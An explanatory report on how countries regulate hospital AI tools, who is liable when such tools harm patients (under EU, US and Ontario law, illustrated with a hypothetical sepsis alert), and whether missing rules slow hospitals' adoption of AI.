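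In Zambia, researchers who evaluated an AI tool that screens for diabetic eye disease identified affordability and usability as the main barriers to adopting it, and poor telecommunications made it harder to use. In rural China, 22 clinicians interviewed about a decision support system doubted whether it was trustworthy and suited to local conditions. A regulator's approval might have reassured the Chinese clinicians about safety, but not about whether the system suited their clinics, and it would not have fixed Zambia's telecommunications.

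### Relying on another country's approval

A regulator that cannot assess a tool itself can use another regulator's work, which WHO calls reliance. The relying country gives significant weight to a foreign assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. It can accept the foreign decision outright or run a shorter review of its own. Rich countries do this too. Singapore offers shorter reviews for devices that regulators in places such as the United States, the EU or Japan have already approved, and its new WHO status means other countries can now use Singapore as a reference.

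Reliance saves scarce staff from repeating work, and it is much better than no check. It is also fairly safe for most medical equipment, since a thermometer that is accurate in Berlin should be accurate in Kathmandu. AI is less likely to work equally well in another country, partly because of simple arithmetic.

Suppose a tool for tuberculosis flags 90% of people who have the disease and clears 90% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have tuberculosis, it flags 180 sick people and 80 healthy ones, so 69% of its alarms are right. In a general screening programme where 10 of every 1,000 people have the disease, the same tool flags 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones, so only 8% of its alarms are right. The programme then needs to give 108 people a laboratory test to find 9 cases, and a district hospital may not have that many tests.

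The software also often gets worse. Patients may have other illnesses besides the one it is designed to detect, or an older X-ray machine may produce images unlike those it was trained on. Nasir and colleagues explain that skin cancer tools have a related problem because the available images come largely from white patients.

Differences in care can be just as dangerous. Nasir and colleagues also describe a 1997 study of a model that predicted the outcome of pneumonia. The model predicted fewer complications for patients with asthma, which was accurate in its data, but those patients did better because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. If another hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it could deny asthma patients the treatment that had kept them safe. A foreign regulator could miss this danger even after confirming that the predictions were accurate where the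 data came from.

A country that relies on foreign approvals is also exposed to decisions it had no part in. When the FDA chooses not to review a type of decision support software, other countries have no American approval to rely on. Software also changes after approval, so the relying regulator has to know whether the version on sale is the one its foreign counterpart assessed. A sensible minimum would be to accept the foreign approval for general safety but require a local test before routine use. For a simple test, a hospital could run the tool in the background for some weeks and compare its output with confirmed diagnoses, provided it has the staff and laboratory capacity to confirm them.

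### The three tools in Victoria and Nepal

Nepal is a useful comparison with Victoria because it has no well-developed system for assessing medical software. Its main law on medical products, from 1978, is about medicines. The government adopted a national AI policy in August 2025, but the policy does not itself create a regulator. Doctors still need a licence, and a 2018 privacy law protects personal information.

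| Tool | Public hospital in Victoria | Hospital in Nepal |
|---|---|---|
| Chest-CT triage tool | Must be on the national register; hospital should assess risks and benefits first | No established national check of the software; hospital can ask the seller for proof of foreign approval |
| Sepsis alert in the record system | Needs registration, even if the hospital built it | No established check; many hospitals lack the connected records it needs |
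| General chatbot used by a doctor | No product check; hospital should approve and monitor the use, and the doctor must not act on the answer alone | No product check; the doctor's professional duties and privacy law apply |

For the CT tool, the practical difference depends on the seller. A large manufacturer will probably offer the Nepali hospital the same product it has registered in Australia. A small company with no approval anywhere can also offer its software, and the hospital has no national register to check.

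Victoria is strict about tools that hospitals make themselves, as the sepsis alert shows. In one case study in the state's standards, a hospital adds an algorithm to an existing patient portal to warn doctors when someone is deteriorating after surgery. The portal previously only stored information, but the algorithm makes it a medical device, and the hospital may not use it until it is registered or shown to qualify for an exclusion or exemption. If the portal cannot function as intended without the algorithm, the hospital itself must obtain the approval. In the EU or Singapore, a hospital might be able to use an exemption for the same project.

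Nepal has no comparable rule, but fewer hospitals there could build such an alert. Neupane and Mishra describe fragmented record systems that do not exchange data between public and private providers, and an alert cannot warn anyone in time if laboratory results arrive a day late.

The chatbot has neither of these obstacles. It needs only a phone and a connection, so it is the easiest of the three tools to obtain, although no regulator has checked it. Victoria's standards discuss a doctor who uses a chatbot to choose a treatment for a patient with a rare condition. The doctor may use it for research if the hospital has approved this, no sensitive information leaks, and the doctor checks the answer against journals, guidelines or colleagues. A doctor in a remote Nepali clinic may have no specialist colleague to ask and no journal subscription, so a chatbot is more tempting there and its mistakes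 are harder to catch.

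## Who is liable when hospital AI harms a patient?

When hospital AI harms a patient, the patient or family can usually seek compensation by proving that a clinician or the hospital was negligent, or that the product was defective. Few European countries have liability standards written for AI in health. The clinician and the hospital are usually easier to sue than the developer, but that may change in the EU, where from 9 December 2026 a new directive treats software as a product and helps patients get evidence from its maker.

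### Three routes to compensation

To win a malpractice claim, a patient must prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonable colleague, and so caused an injury that money can compensate, according to Chambers' legal guide *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026). AI makes breach harder to judge, because nobody has settled how far a reasonable doctor should trust a tool that is usually right. A doctor could be sued for following a wrong recommendation or for overriding a correct one. Sometimes the doctor cannot detect the error. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives an example from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, in which software makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results and the doctor has no way to check.

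A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of staff it employs. It can also be negligent itself, and Chambers lists the selection, implementation and oversight of AI tools, along with training, as possible sources of liability. But there is no agreed minimum standard, so if most hospitals install a tool without local validation, a hospital that did the same can argue that it behaved like its peers.

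Product liability depends on whether the product was unsafe. A wrong output doesn't prove this, because every predictive tool misses some cases. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by the news site Medical Brief, expects patients to have trouble finding out how the software works, proposing a reasonable alternative design, and proving that the AI caused the harm. He adds that the doctor, hospital and developer may blame one another.

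### A sepsis alert that stays silent

Suppose a woman is on a ward with a urinary infection. Overnight her heart rate rises and her blood pressure falls, but the hospital's sepsis alert does not go off. The nurse is reassured by the lack of an alert and calls a doctor six hours later than she otherwise would have, and the woman dies of sepsis.

Her family could sue the nurse, the hospital and the developer. Their lawyer would first want to know why the alert didn't go off. The model may have rated the woman as low-risk, which would suggest the developer was responsible. The hospital looks more responsible if it had raised the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, or if laboratory results reached the record too late for the model to use.

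To win a claim against the nurse, the family must prove that a reasonable nurse would have called a doctor on those vital signs, with or without an alert. This may be the easiest claim to prove, since the signs are in the chart and nurses recognised sepsis long before software did. The family could argue that the hospital is liable because managers never tested the alert on local patients or never told staff that the absence of an alert doesn't rule out sepsis. To win against the developer, they need evidence that the alert performed worse than it should have, or that the developer hid the alert's limits.

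| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and nursing notes | Hospital | Whether the nurse should have acted without an alert |
| Alert logs and threshold settings | Hospital, sometimes the developer | Whether the model ran, and why no alarm sounded |
| Local test results and committee minutes | Hospital | Whether managers knew how many cases the alert missed |
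| Training data, test results, complaints from other hospitals | Developer | Whether the alert was defective, and what the developer knew |

The family can usually get the patient's own record but may need a court order for the rest. By then the logs may no longer exist. When Article 26 of the EU AI Act starts to apply, hospitals will have to keep them for at least six months. Families often take longer than that to sue, so a hospital may delete the best evidence in the case without breaching the Act.

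Even with all the evidence, the family could lose on causation. Many courts ask whether the patient would more likely than not have survived with proper care. If the 4% rise in mortality for each hour's delay, mentioned earlier, is a relative increase that compounds, a six-hour delay multiplies the risk of death by 1.04⁶, or about 1.27. Of every 127 patients who die after such a delay, 100 would have died anyway and 27 would have lived, so the chance that the delay caused a given death is about 21%. That chance would pass 50% only after a delay of about 18 hours. An average is weak evidence about one patient, though, and a medical expert might testify that each hour mattered much more for someone with this woman's condition. Some US states also compensate families for a lost chance of survival, even when that chance was below 50%.

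### The EU's new product liability law

The EU rewrote its rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Product Liability Directive. Lawyers disagreed about whether software alone was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive covers stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024), but excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially.

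The woman's family would not have to prove that the developer was careless. They would have to prove that the alert was defective and that the defect caused her death, and the directive makes both easier:

- A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm.
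- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The one about safety requirements will be less useful for medical AI until August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties for devices apply, though device law already sets some requirements. Neither the nurse's mistake nor any term in the developer's contract with the hospital reduces what the developer owes the family.

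Hospitals that only use a purchased tool mostly fall outside this law. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not cover a French hospital where a heated mattress had burned a 13-year-old boy, because the hospital was only a user of the mattress. French law could still make it pay. Hospitals that make their own products are more exposed to liability. In 2001 the same court applied that directive to a Danish hospital that had made a fluid that ruined a donor kidney. A hospital that builds its own sepsis alert can therefore avoid review by a notified body under the in-house exemption and still be liable as the manufacturer. A hospital that substantially modifies a purchased tool could also be liable as the manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, anyone who makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control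 and puts the result into service counts as its manufacturer.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. With fewer than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken initial steps and five that had made no known progress. More may have finished since, because Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn. If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and have to use the older national law. Northern Ireland has the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the United Kingdom does not have to adopt the directive.

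The new rules cover only products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, so most tools in hospitals will fall under the old rules for some years. National laws will also differ slightly. In most countries a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland does not allow this defence. The defence may be weak for a sepsis alert if a simple test on local patients would have revealed the problem.

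In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, such as those against a hospital. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The family therefore gets new help only with a claim against the developer, not with one against the hospital.

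Members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in their house. The law on defective products covers such a charger, and it now covers software too. Cases are harder for patients when the software worked as designed but the hospital used it badly.

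### Malpractice law and vendor contracts in the United States

US malpractice and product liability law is mostly state law, and a developer can often argue that the doctor made the decision. This argument succeeded in an Alabama wrongful-death case decided in 2023. Two family doctors owned a clinic that ran up to 31 physical tests on patients and entered the results into screening software from the company HeartWise, which generated a report. The opinion, on FindLaw, includes a description of the software as a screening program that left treatment to the clinic's medical staff. Bettelheim reports that the developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. According to the copy on Justia, the state's supreme court reversed part of the trial court's judgment, which had favoured all the defendants, so some claims against the clinic or its doctors apparently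 survived.

The software may not have been AI in the current sense, but any AI developer can put a similar term in a licence. US device law gives developers another reason to do so. Decision-support software can stay outside FDA review if a clinician can independently check the basis for its recommendations, and the developer can later cite that feature as proof that the clinician was responsible.

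FDA clearance is usually not a complete defence. The US Supreme Court has blocked many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review, but generally not claims over devices cleared through a 510(k) submission, the route most medical AI takes.

Contracts then determine who finally pays. A vendor may cap its liability or include an indemnification clause, under which the hospital covers the vendor's losses if a patient sues. Suppose the sepsis case settles for $2 million and the contract caps the vendor's share at one year's fee of $200,000. The hospital, or its insurer, pays the remaining $1.8 million even if the fault was mainly in the software. Chambers warns that professional liability policies may not adequately cover claims involving AI.

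Doctors have begun to campaign against these arrangements. On 29 October 2026 the AMA released a framework that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's reasoning that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

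Two weeks later the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation held responsible for harmful errors. Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice* describes earlier principles that already assigned all applicable liability to whoever mandates the use of AI.

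It is reasonable to demand responsibility for mandated tools, since a doctor who cannot refuse a tool has little chance to avoid its errors. The legal shield is harder to defend. The AMA wants manufacturers to pay instead, but a legislature could pass the shield without changing the rest of the law. In a case like the Alabama one, the shield might then protect the doctors while the licence protected the developer, leaving the family with nobody to sue. The phrase "as intended" would also cause disputes. Developers often tell doctors to use their own judgement, so a doctor who simply followed the software may not have used it as intended. A shield for physicians would also not help the nurse in the sepsis case.

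Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI performs. Each group has a financial interest in its position.

### Ontario, where ordinary negligence law applies

Ontario has no statute that makes developers liable for defective products without proof of fault, so its courts would decide the whole sepsis case under general negligence law. The hospital would be liable for the nurse's negligence because it employs the nurse. But since a 1980 decision of the province's Court of Appeal, hospitals have generally not been liable for the mistakes of independent doctors who work in them.

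To succeed against the developer, the family would have to prove careless design or a failure to warn. The warning claim looks more promising. In 1995 the Supreme Court of Canada held a breast implant manufacturer liable for not properly warning surgeons about ruptures, and said that the duty to warn continues after sale. A developer that learned from other hospitals that its alert was missing cases would probably have to tell this hospital too. However, the family would need access to the developer's complaint files to prove what the developer knew, and Ontario courts have no equivalent of the EU's presumptions for cases where the evidence is too technical.

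The claim could still fail on causation. In a 2003 case about a woman who had lost her leg to an infection, Ontario's Court of Appeal refused to award compensation for the loss of a less than 50% chance of a better outcome. The sepsis family would lose if its only evidence on causation were the average figures for a six-hour delay.

### Voluntary frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

A voluntary framework can affect all of these negligence claims. "Reasonable care" is imprecise, so lawyers on both sides look for documents that describe what careful hospitals do.

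US courts have long let juries consider accreditation standards as evidence of what a hospital should have done. The Supreme Court of Illinois did so in 1965, in the case of a college football player who had his leg amputated after a hospital failed to act on signs that his cast was too tight. The standards helped the jury decide the question but did not settle it. The Joint Commission, whose standards featured in that case, published guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. A lawyer could try to use that guidance in the same way, though it is not an accreditation requirement.

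A hospital has good evidence of reasonable care if it followed a respected framework, tested the sepsis alert on its own patients and trained its nurses. If it skipped the recommended test, the family's lawyer can ask why. The family would still have to prove that the omission mattered, for example by showing that the test would have revealed that the alert missed many older patients.

Compliance is not a complete defence, either. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 1995 that a doctor who follows standard medical practice is generally not negligent, unless the practice has risks so obvious that anyone could see them. A hospital's records can also be used against it, even if it does most things right. Suppose its test found that the alert missed 40% of sepsis cases, and managers switched it on without telling the nurses. The test report would be the family's best evidence. This gives hospitals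 a reason not to look for problems, but a hospital that never looked would have little to show a court if the family argued that it should have.

A hospital's own promises can also be used against it. Chambers describes a lawsuit against a large US health insurer over an algorithm involved in coverage decisions. A federal court let contract claims proceed because the insurer's policy documents had promised that clinical staff would make those decisions, and later ordered broad disclosure about the algorithm. A hospital that tells patients a doctor checks every AI result should make sure this is true.

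A rule can influence what counts as reasonable even if it never takes effect. The US government proposed stricter security requirements for patient data but missed its spring 2026 target for finishing them. Chambers reports that careful organisations follow the proposal because regulators, insurers and plaintiffs increasingly treat it as a description of reasonable security. Alaap Shah, a health lawyer interviewed in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), similarly advises healthcare organisations to govern their own AI so that they can defend themselves later. Lawyers earn money from such advice, but it is consistent with how courts have treated accreditation standards.

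In reported judgments, no court appears to have used a voluntary AI framework to decide whether a hospital took reasonable care. The frameworks are new, malpractice cases take years, and most settle without a judgment.

The closest parallel is a case about ordinary record software. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) describes a doctor who ordered monitoring for a patient and approved a batch of orders without noticing that the software had set a default start time of 10 a.m. The patient went without continuous monitoring and suffered a severe permanent disability. After settling with the hospital, the plaintiff sued the software's developer. The trial court ruled for the developer, partly because the software complied with government standards. A federal appeals court revived the claim in 2022 despite that compliance.

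## Does a lack of rules slow adoption by hospitals?

A lack of rules probably makes some hospitals slower to adopt some AI tools, but no study appears to have measured the effect directly. Governments and clinicians often name legal uncertainty as an obstacle, but new laws can create uncertainty too. The best causal evidence is about the effects of having rules rather than a lack of them, and most of those rules were for other kinds of technology.

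### Two opposite predictions

Without AI-specific rules, hospitals will probably adopt AI faster, because the tools are cheaper to adopt. If the law sets no AI-specific duties, a hospital doesn't have to pay trained staff to oversee a tool or pay to store its logs. A developer that needs no approval can also start selling sooner and perhaps charge less.

A lack of rules also makes a tool riskier to adopt. Without an outside check, a hospital knows less about whether the tool works. Without settled liability law, it can't predict what it might have to pay if the tool harms a patient. We would therefore expect hospitals in countries without these rules to wait.

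A lack of rules can lower a hospital's compliance costs while making its liability harder to predict. Suppose a sepsis alert is worth $200,000 a year to a hospital after vendor fees. Under a clear law, compliance costs $60,000 and the hospital's lawyers expect claims to average $20,000, which leaves $120,000. Without the law, compliance costs nothing, but the lawyers think claims are equally likely to cost $10,000 or $300,000 a year, depending on what the courts decide. The average is $155,000, so the alert is still worth $45,000. A large hospital group might accept that risk, but a small hospital that couldn't afford $300,000 in claims probably wouldn't.

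The result depends heavily on the assumed figures, and nobody has reliable ones for hospital AI. If the worst case were $100,000, claims would average $55,000, and the hospital would be better off without the law.

Slower adoption can have benefits. A hospital that waits for better evidence may avoid buying a sepsis alert that misses many cases.

### What governments told the WHO

The most quoted evidence comes from a survey by WHO's European office, whose region extends into Central Asia. Of its 53 member states, 50 answered between June 2024 and March 2025. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) reports that 86% of these countries called legal uncertainty the primary barrier to adopting AI, and 78% cited cost as a major obstacle. ICT&health's *Only 8% of WHO Europe states have health AI strategies* (2025) more cautiously describes the 86% as the share that reported legal uncertainty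 at all. Legal uncertainty was the top barrier in the sense that more countries named it than any other, and at least 32 of the 50 must have named both legal uncertainty and cost.

UN News' *UN calls for legal safeguards for AI in healthcare* (2025) explains that the questionnaire went to countries, not hospitals. National officials know which laws their country lacks, but they are less likely to know why a particular hospital decided against a triage tool. The reason might have been the price or an incompatible scanner.

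Some governments may not have known their own legal position well. Forty-three countries cited legal uncertainty, but only 23 had assessed the gaps in their law, so at least 20 of the 43 had not done so.

Legal uncertainty had not stopped adoption, but it may have slowed it. Thirty-two countries (64%) reported using AI in diagnosis, mostly to read images and detect disease, and at least 25 of them also named legal uncertainty as a barrier. The survey can't show whether adoption was slower as a result, because a country where a few hospitals use AI could count the same as one where most do.

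Governments can face legal uncertainty even when they have an AI law. The EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024, yet at least 20 of its 27 members must have named legal uncertainty, since only seven of the 50 governments that answered did not. The Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply, and nobody had explained in detail how it would fit with device law. Euronews (2025) adds that 27 of the 50 countries had at least one agency responsible for assessing and approving AI in health, while fewer had one that monitored how hospitals used it.

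The same office published a separate report on the EU, *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (WHO/Europe, 2026). EU governments named cost, legal uncertainty and poor data quality as their main obstacles, according to ICT&health (2026). The report uses answers from the earlier survey, so it can't show whether the AI Act reassured governments once they had lived with it for a while.

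The EU report allows a rough comparison between EU members and the region's other countries. According to UNRIC, a UN information centre, 74% of EU members (20 of 27) used AI in diagnosis. Subtracting these from the regional total leaves 12 of the 23 other countries, or 52%. For patient chatbots, the shares are 63% in the EU and 35% elsewhere in the region. Countries covered by an AI law were therefore more likely to use AI in hospitals, but the law was too new to have caused this, and EU members are richer on average.

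The survey's clearest finding was that 92% of countries thought clear liability rules would help adoption, while only four (8%) had liability standards for AI in health. Respondents could easily agree on this because each could imagine the rule they would like, but the effect on adoption would depend on the rule. A law that made hospitals pay for every AI error, even when they had not been careless, would be clear, and many hospitals would probably buy less AI because of it.

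In its account of the survey, ICT&health warns that without clear liability rules, clinicians may either hesitate to use AI or rely on it too much. Those who rely on it too much would still count as successful adopters in an adoption survey.

### What clinicians say about it

Interviews can show how legal uncertainty affects a decision, but not how often it does. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals at eight institutions. None knew of any Jordanian law covering which clinical AI they could use, who approves it, or who is liable when it causes harm. A psychiatrist said this made every AI-assisted decision feel "like standing on sand". Many said they would protect themselves by keeping to conventional practice, whatever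 the AI recommended, until such rules existed.

This fits the second prediction, but participants were more cautious about some tools than others. One was comfortable with software that flags an abnormal heart tracing but deeply uncomfortable with software that recommends a drug, because a prescription ends the discussion that a flag would start. Several wanted things that a hospital could provide without a national law. A cardiologist wanted proof that a tool worked safely on local patients, and an oncology nurse would trust a tool if the hospital had verified it.

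Other obstacles had nothing to do with law. A nurse at a public hospital in Irbid described wards where staff still write on paper and not every nursing station has a computer. Private hospitals had much better equipment. A liability statute could make the private hospitals more confident, but it would make little difference at the Irbid hospital until it had working electronic records.

The Jordanian study is limited evidence about adoption. The interviewers asked everyone about accountability, so the subject was certain to come up. Some participants had used AI or similar tools, but others were imagining how they would react, and one general practitioner said they had never seen AI in a clinic. People who expect to be cautious may behave differently once they have a tool that saves them time.

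At one Dutch teaching hospital, people who already worked with AI complained about new laws. *Exploring the complex nature of implementation of Artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Leenen, Hiemstra and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 people at the 942-bed hospital between November 2023 and January 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act. The hospital's chief medical information officer could hardly keep track of the changes and doubted that doctors could. A legal expert was trying to work out how national, European and global rules related to one another. Researchers knew the rules for research but were much less familiar with medical device law, which applies once a model moves from research into patient care.

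Some of the same people welcomed the new laws because they expected the laws to make AI safer and more reliable. They also described problems that regulation had not caused. Many projects began with an interesting technique instead of a clinical need. Teams often consulted the IT department or lawyers only after building a model, and most prototypes never reached patients.

The Jordanian participants knew of no AI law in their country and the Dutch had several on the way, but both groups were unsure what they were allowed to do. This suggests that clarity matters more than the number of rules. The conclusion is tentative because the groups differed in other ways. The Dutch participants were mostly building AI, while the Jordanians were considering tools that someone else would supply.

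*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies of emergency departments. It lists unclear regulation as one of several persistent barriers, along with weak plans for monitoring and too few tests outside the original hospital. Successful adoption depended more consistently on links to the record system, a good fit with daily work and the involvement of clinicians than on the accuracy of the algorithm alone. The review probably understates legal obstacles, because a hospital whose lawyers rejected a tool at the start would have had nothing to publish.

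### What privacy laws did to electronic records

To find out whether rules cause slower adoption, researchers need to compare places that changed their rules with similar places that did not. Nobody seems to have done this yet for hospital AI, but economists have done it for electronic health records.

In the early 2000s, about half of US states had laws restricting hospitals from releasing patient information without permission. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2009) estimates that these laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by more than 24%.

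Comparing states directly would have been unreliable because those with privacy laws were larger and richer. In an earlier draft, Miller and Tucker (2008) addressed this in data on 2,910 hospitals by using two signs of how much a state's residents cared about privacy: how many had signed up to block telemarketing calls and how strongly the state opposed national identity cards. Both help to predict whether a state has a medical privacy law, and neither has an obvious direct connection with hospital software. The economists then measured how adoption varied with only the differences in privacy law that these signs predicted, which is called an instrumental variable estimate.

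The method fails if privacy-minded patients discourage hospitals from adopting electronic records even without a privacy law. As a check, Miller and Tucker repeated the analysis for software that is no more useful when other hospitals have it. They found no significant effect, which makes a general dislike of technology in those states a less likely explanation.

The check also helps explain why the laws mattered. A record system is more useful to a hospital that can exchange files with its neighbours. In states without a hospital privacy law, one hospital's adoption made a neighbour about 7% more likely to adopt. In states with such a law, the effect was tiny and not statistically significant.

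This result supports the first prediction, that rules make technology more costly or less useful to adopt. But the mechanism does not apply to much of hospital AI. A chest-CT triage tool, for example, works equally well whether or not other hospitals have one. The result is more relevant to tools that need data from several hospitals, such as software that compares a new scan with older ones taken elsewhere.

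Privacy law had a different effect when states also provided money. *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, by Idris Adjerid and colleagues, concerns health information exchanges, which let separate hospitals and clinics share records. The researchers followed local healthcare markets from 2004 to 2009. Simmons (2016), in *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care*, summarises the results:

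| State's approach | Effect on health information exchanges |
|---|---|
| Financial or other incentives plus a requirement for patients' consent | 11% net rise in the likelihood of a working exchange |
| Incentives without privacy rules | No measurable gain |
| Privacy rules without incentives | Fewer exchanges |

Exchanges in states with both measures also reported fewer problems with patients' privacy concerns. The money may have paid for the system and the consent rule made it acceptable to patients. Or the states that passed both measures may have been more committed to the project from the start, and would have done better anyway.

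If the first explanation is right, a government that passes a law but provides no funds may not get hospitals to adopt AI. Only a quarter of the countries in the WHO survey had allocated money to their priorities for AI in health.

### Rules and the supply of new tools

Rules for developers also affect adoption, because hospitals can only adopt what companies sell. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first medical device of its kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the US approval process than the devices that followed it. By Stern's rough estimate, a delay of that length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

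The delay had little to do with how new the technology was. It shrank meaningfully when the regulator published objective guidelines, which suggests that part of the problem was uncertainty about what evidence a company had to provide. Small companies were less likely to be first, perhaps because they could not afford the wait. Most AI devices take an easier route to market than the high-risk devices in Stern's cost estimate, so the delays for AI may be shorter. But companies that apply now with generative AI devices face the same kind of uncertainty, because they cannot know what evidence the FDA will eventually want.

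Too little testing can also reduce adoption. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* uses the differences between EU and US device rules to estimate how much testing before sale is worthwhile. In its economic model, "without information from regulatory testing, risk shuts down the market", because buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones stop buying. The study estimates that the US required close to the best amount of testing, and that more testing in the EU could have raised the overall benefit from devices there by 20%. This is the best support for the second prediction, at least for devices in general.

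*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) gives evidence for the opposite view. It examines what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for certain types of device. Companies, especially small ones with little experience of regulation, produced more and better new technology. More firms entered the market, and medical procedures using these devices became cheaper.

The two results are compatible because Rogers studied established types of device, which hospitals already knew how to judge. Testing such a device provides less new information, so the cost of the test is harder to justify. On that reasoning, lighter rules make more sense for software that measures something simple on an X-ray than for a new system that recommends treatment.

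Neither study fully applies to AI. The accuracy of some AI tools, such as Epic's sepsis model, varies between hospitals, so a test before sale reveals less about them. Official approval might lead more hospitals to buy such a tool, but it wouldn't show whether the tool works on their own wards.

### What managers do when someone mentions the law

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, tested whether reading about AI regulation changes managers' plans to adopt AI. They surveyed more than a thousand US managers online and randomly assigned some to read about a proposed general AI law, the approach of their own industry's regulator, a data privacy law, or the existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights. A comparison group read a text that mentioned safety, bias and privacy but not regulation.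 The researchers then asked each manager how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year.

All four messages reduced the number. The researchers' summary for Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, gives the average as about 3.4 processes. An early draft of the study, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), puts the effect of the general law at about 16%, or roughly half a process per manager. Industry-specific rules had a smaller effect. Managers in healthcare cut their plans, while those in transport did not. The healthcare group also included drug and biotechnology companies, so the result does not reflect hospitals alone.

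This is weaker evidence that regulation slows adoption than it first appears, because managers also became less willing to adopt AI after a reminder of laws that already applied to them. The reminder made them think about their legal position but didn't change it. Managers at a hospital in a country without an AI law can become less willing in the same way when the hospital's lawyer explains negligence.

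The experiment therefore doesn't make the comparison needed here, between clear rules and missing rules. A manager who reads about a proposed law may worry about the cost of compliance, not knowing what the law will require, or both. The managers also reported only their intentions, which didn't commit them to anything. The experiment dates from 2019 or earlier, before hospitals had general chatbots.

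The messages also led managers to plan to spend more of their AI budgets on strategy and less on training employees and buying AI from outside suppliers. If hospitals react in the same way, legal worries could reduce the training that helps staff notice when a tool is wrong. But every message also led managers to give more importance to safety, so patients may have been better off without some of the lost adoption.

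### Why US hospitals adopted AI anyway

Most US hospitals already use some form of predictive AI, although few federal rules cover how they should check or supervise it. This seems to be strong evidence against the view that hospitals wait for clear rules, but US hospitals had other reasons to adopt early.

US hospitals have the electronic records that a predictive model needs. In 2005 only 41% of them had a basic electronic record system, according to Miller and Tucker's draft. A 2009 federal law then offered hospitals money to install such systems, and nearly all of them now have one. A US ward therefore had the data for a sepsis alert before anyone had discussed AI law, whereas a Jordanian ward that keeps its records on paper lacks that data.

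The company that supplies a hospital's electronic records often supplies its AI too. A hospital that already runs Epic's system can use Epic's sepsis model without connecting another company's software to its records, and its lawyers and IT staff already know the supplier. This makes adoption easier, and it may lead managers to see the model as a new feature of a product they already have instead of a separate purchase with its own legal risk.

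Adoption also depends on money for the software and for the people who maintain it. A rich hospital can pay for lawyers, insurance and its own tests, which partly substitute for public rules.

The United States has few AI-specific rules for hospitals but many older laws on devices, malpractice and privacy. Its hospitals have adopted AI widely without an AI statute, but this doesn't establish whether a statute would have changed how much AI they adopted, or which kinds.

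### Which tools and hospitals wait

Legal uncertainty seems most likely to delay tools that recommend a treatment. The Jordanian clinicians accepted software that flags a risk much more readily than software that chooses a drug. After a flag, the doctor still makes the decision and can explain it in the usual way. If a doctor follows the software's recommendation of a drug and the patient is harmed, it is harder to say who made the decision.

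Tools that hospitals build themselves are another likely case. Participants at the Dutch hospital disagreed about whether it should take on a manufacturer's legal responsibilities. Some thought the hospital knew best what its patients needed, while others would leave anything beyond local use to a company with the money and expertise for certification. In such a hospital, a useful model for a rare disease may stay a research project, because the hospital doesn't want to be its manufacturer and there are too few patients for a company to make a profit.

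Products from small companies may also reach hospitals late or not at all. Stern found that small firms were less often the first to introduce a new device, and Rogers found that they responded most to lighter rules. A hospital that wants to limit its legal risk also usually prefers a large vendor with a long list of customers and enough money to pay a claim.

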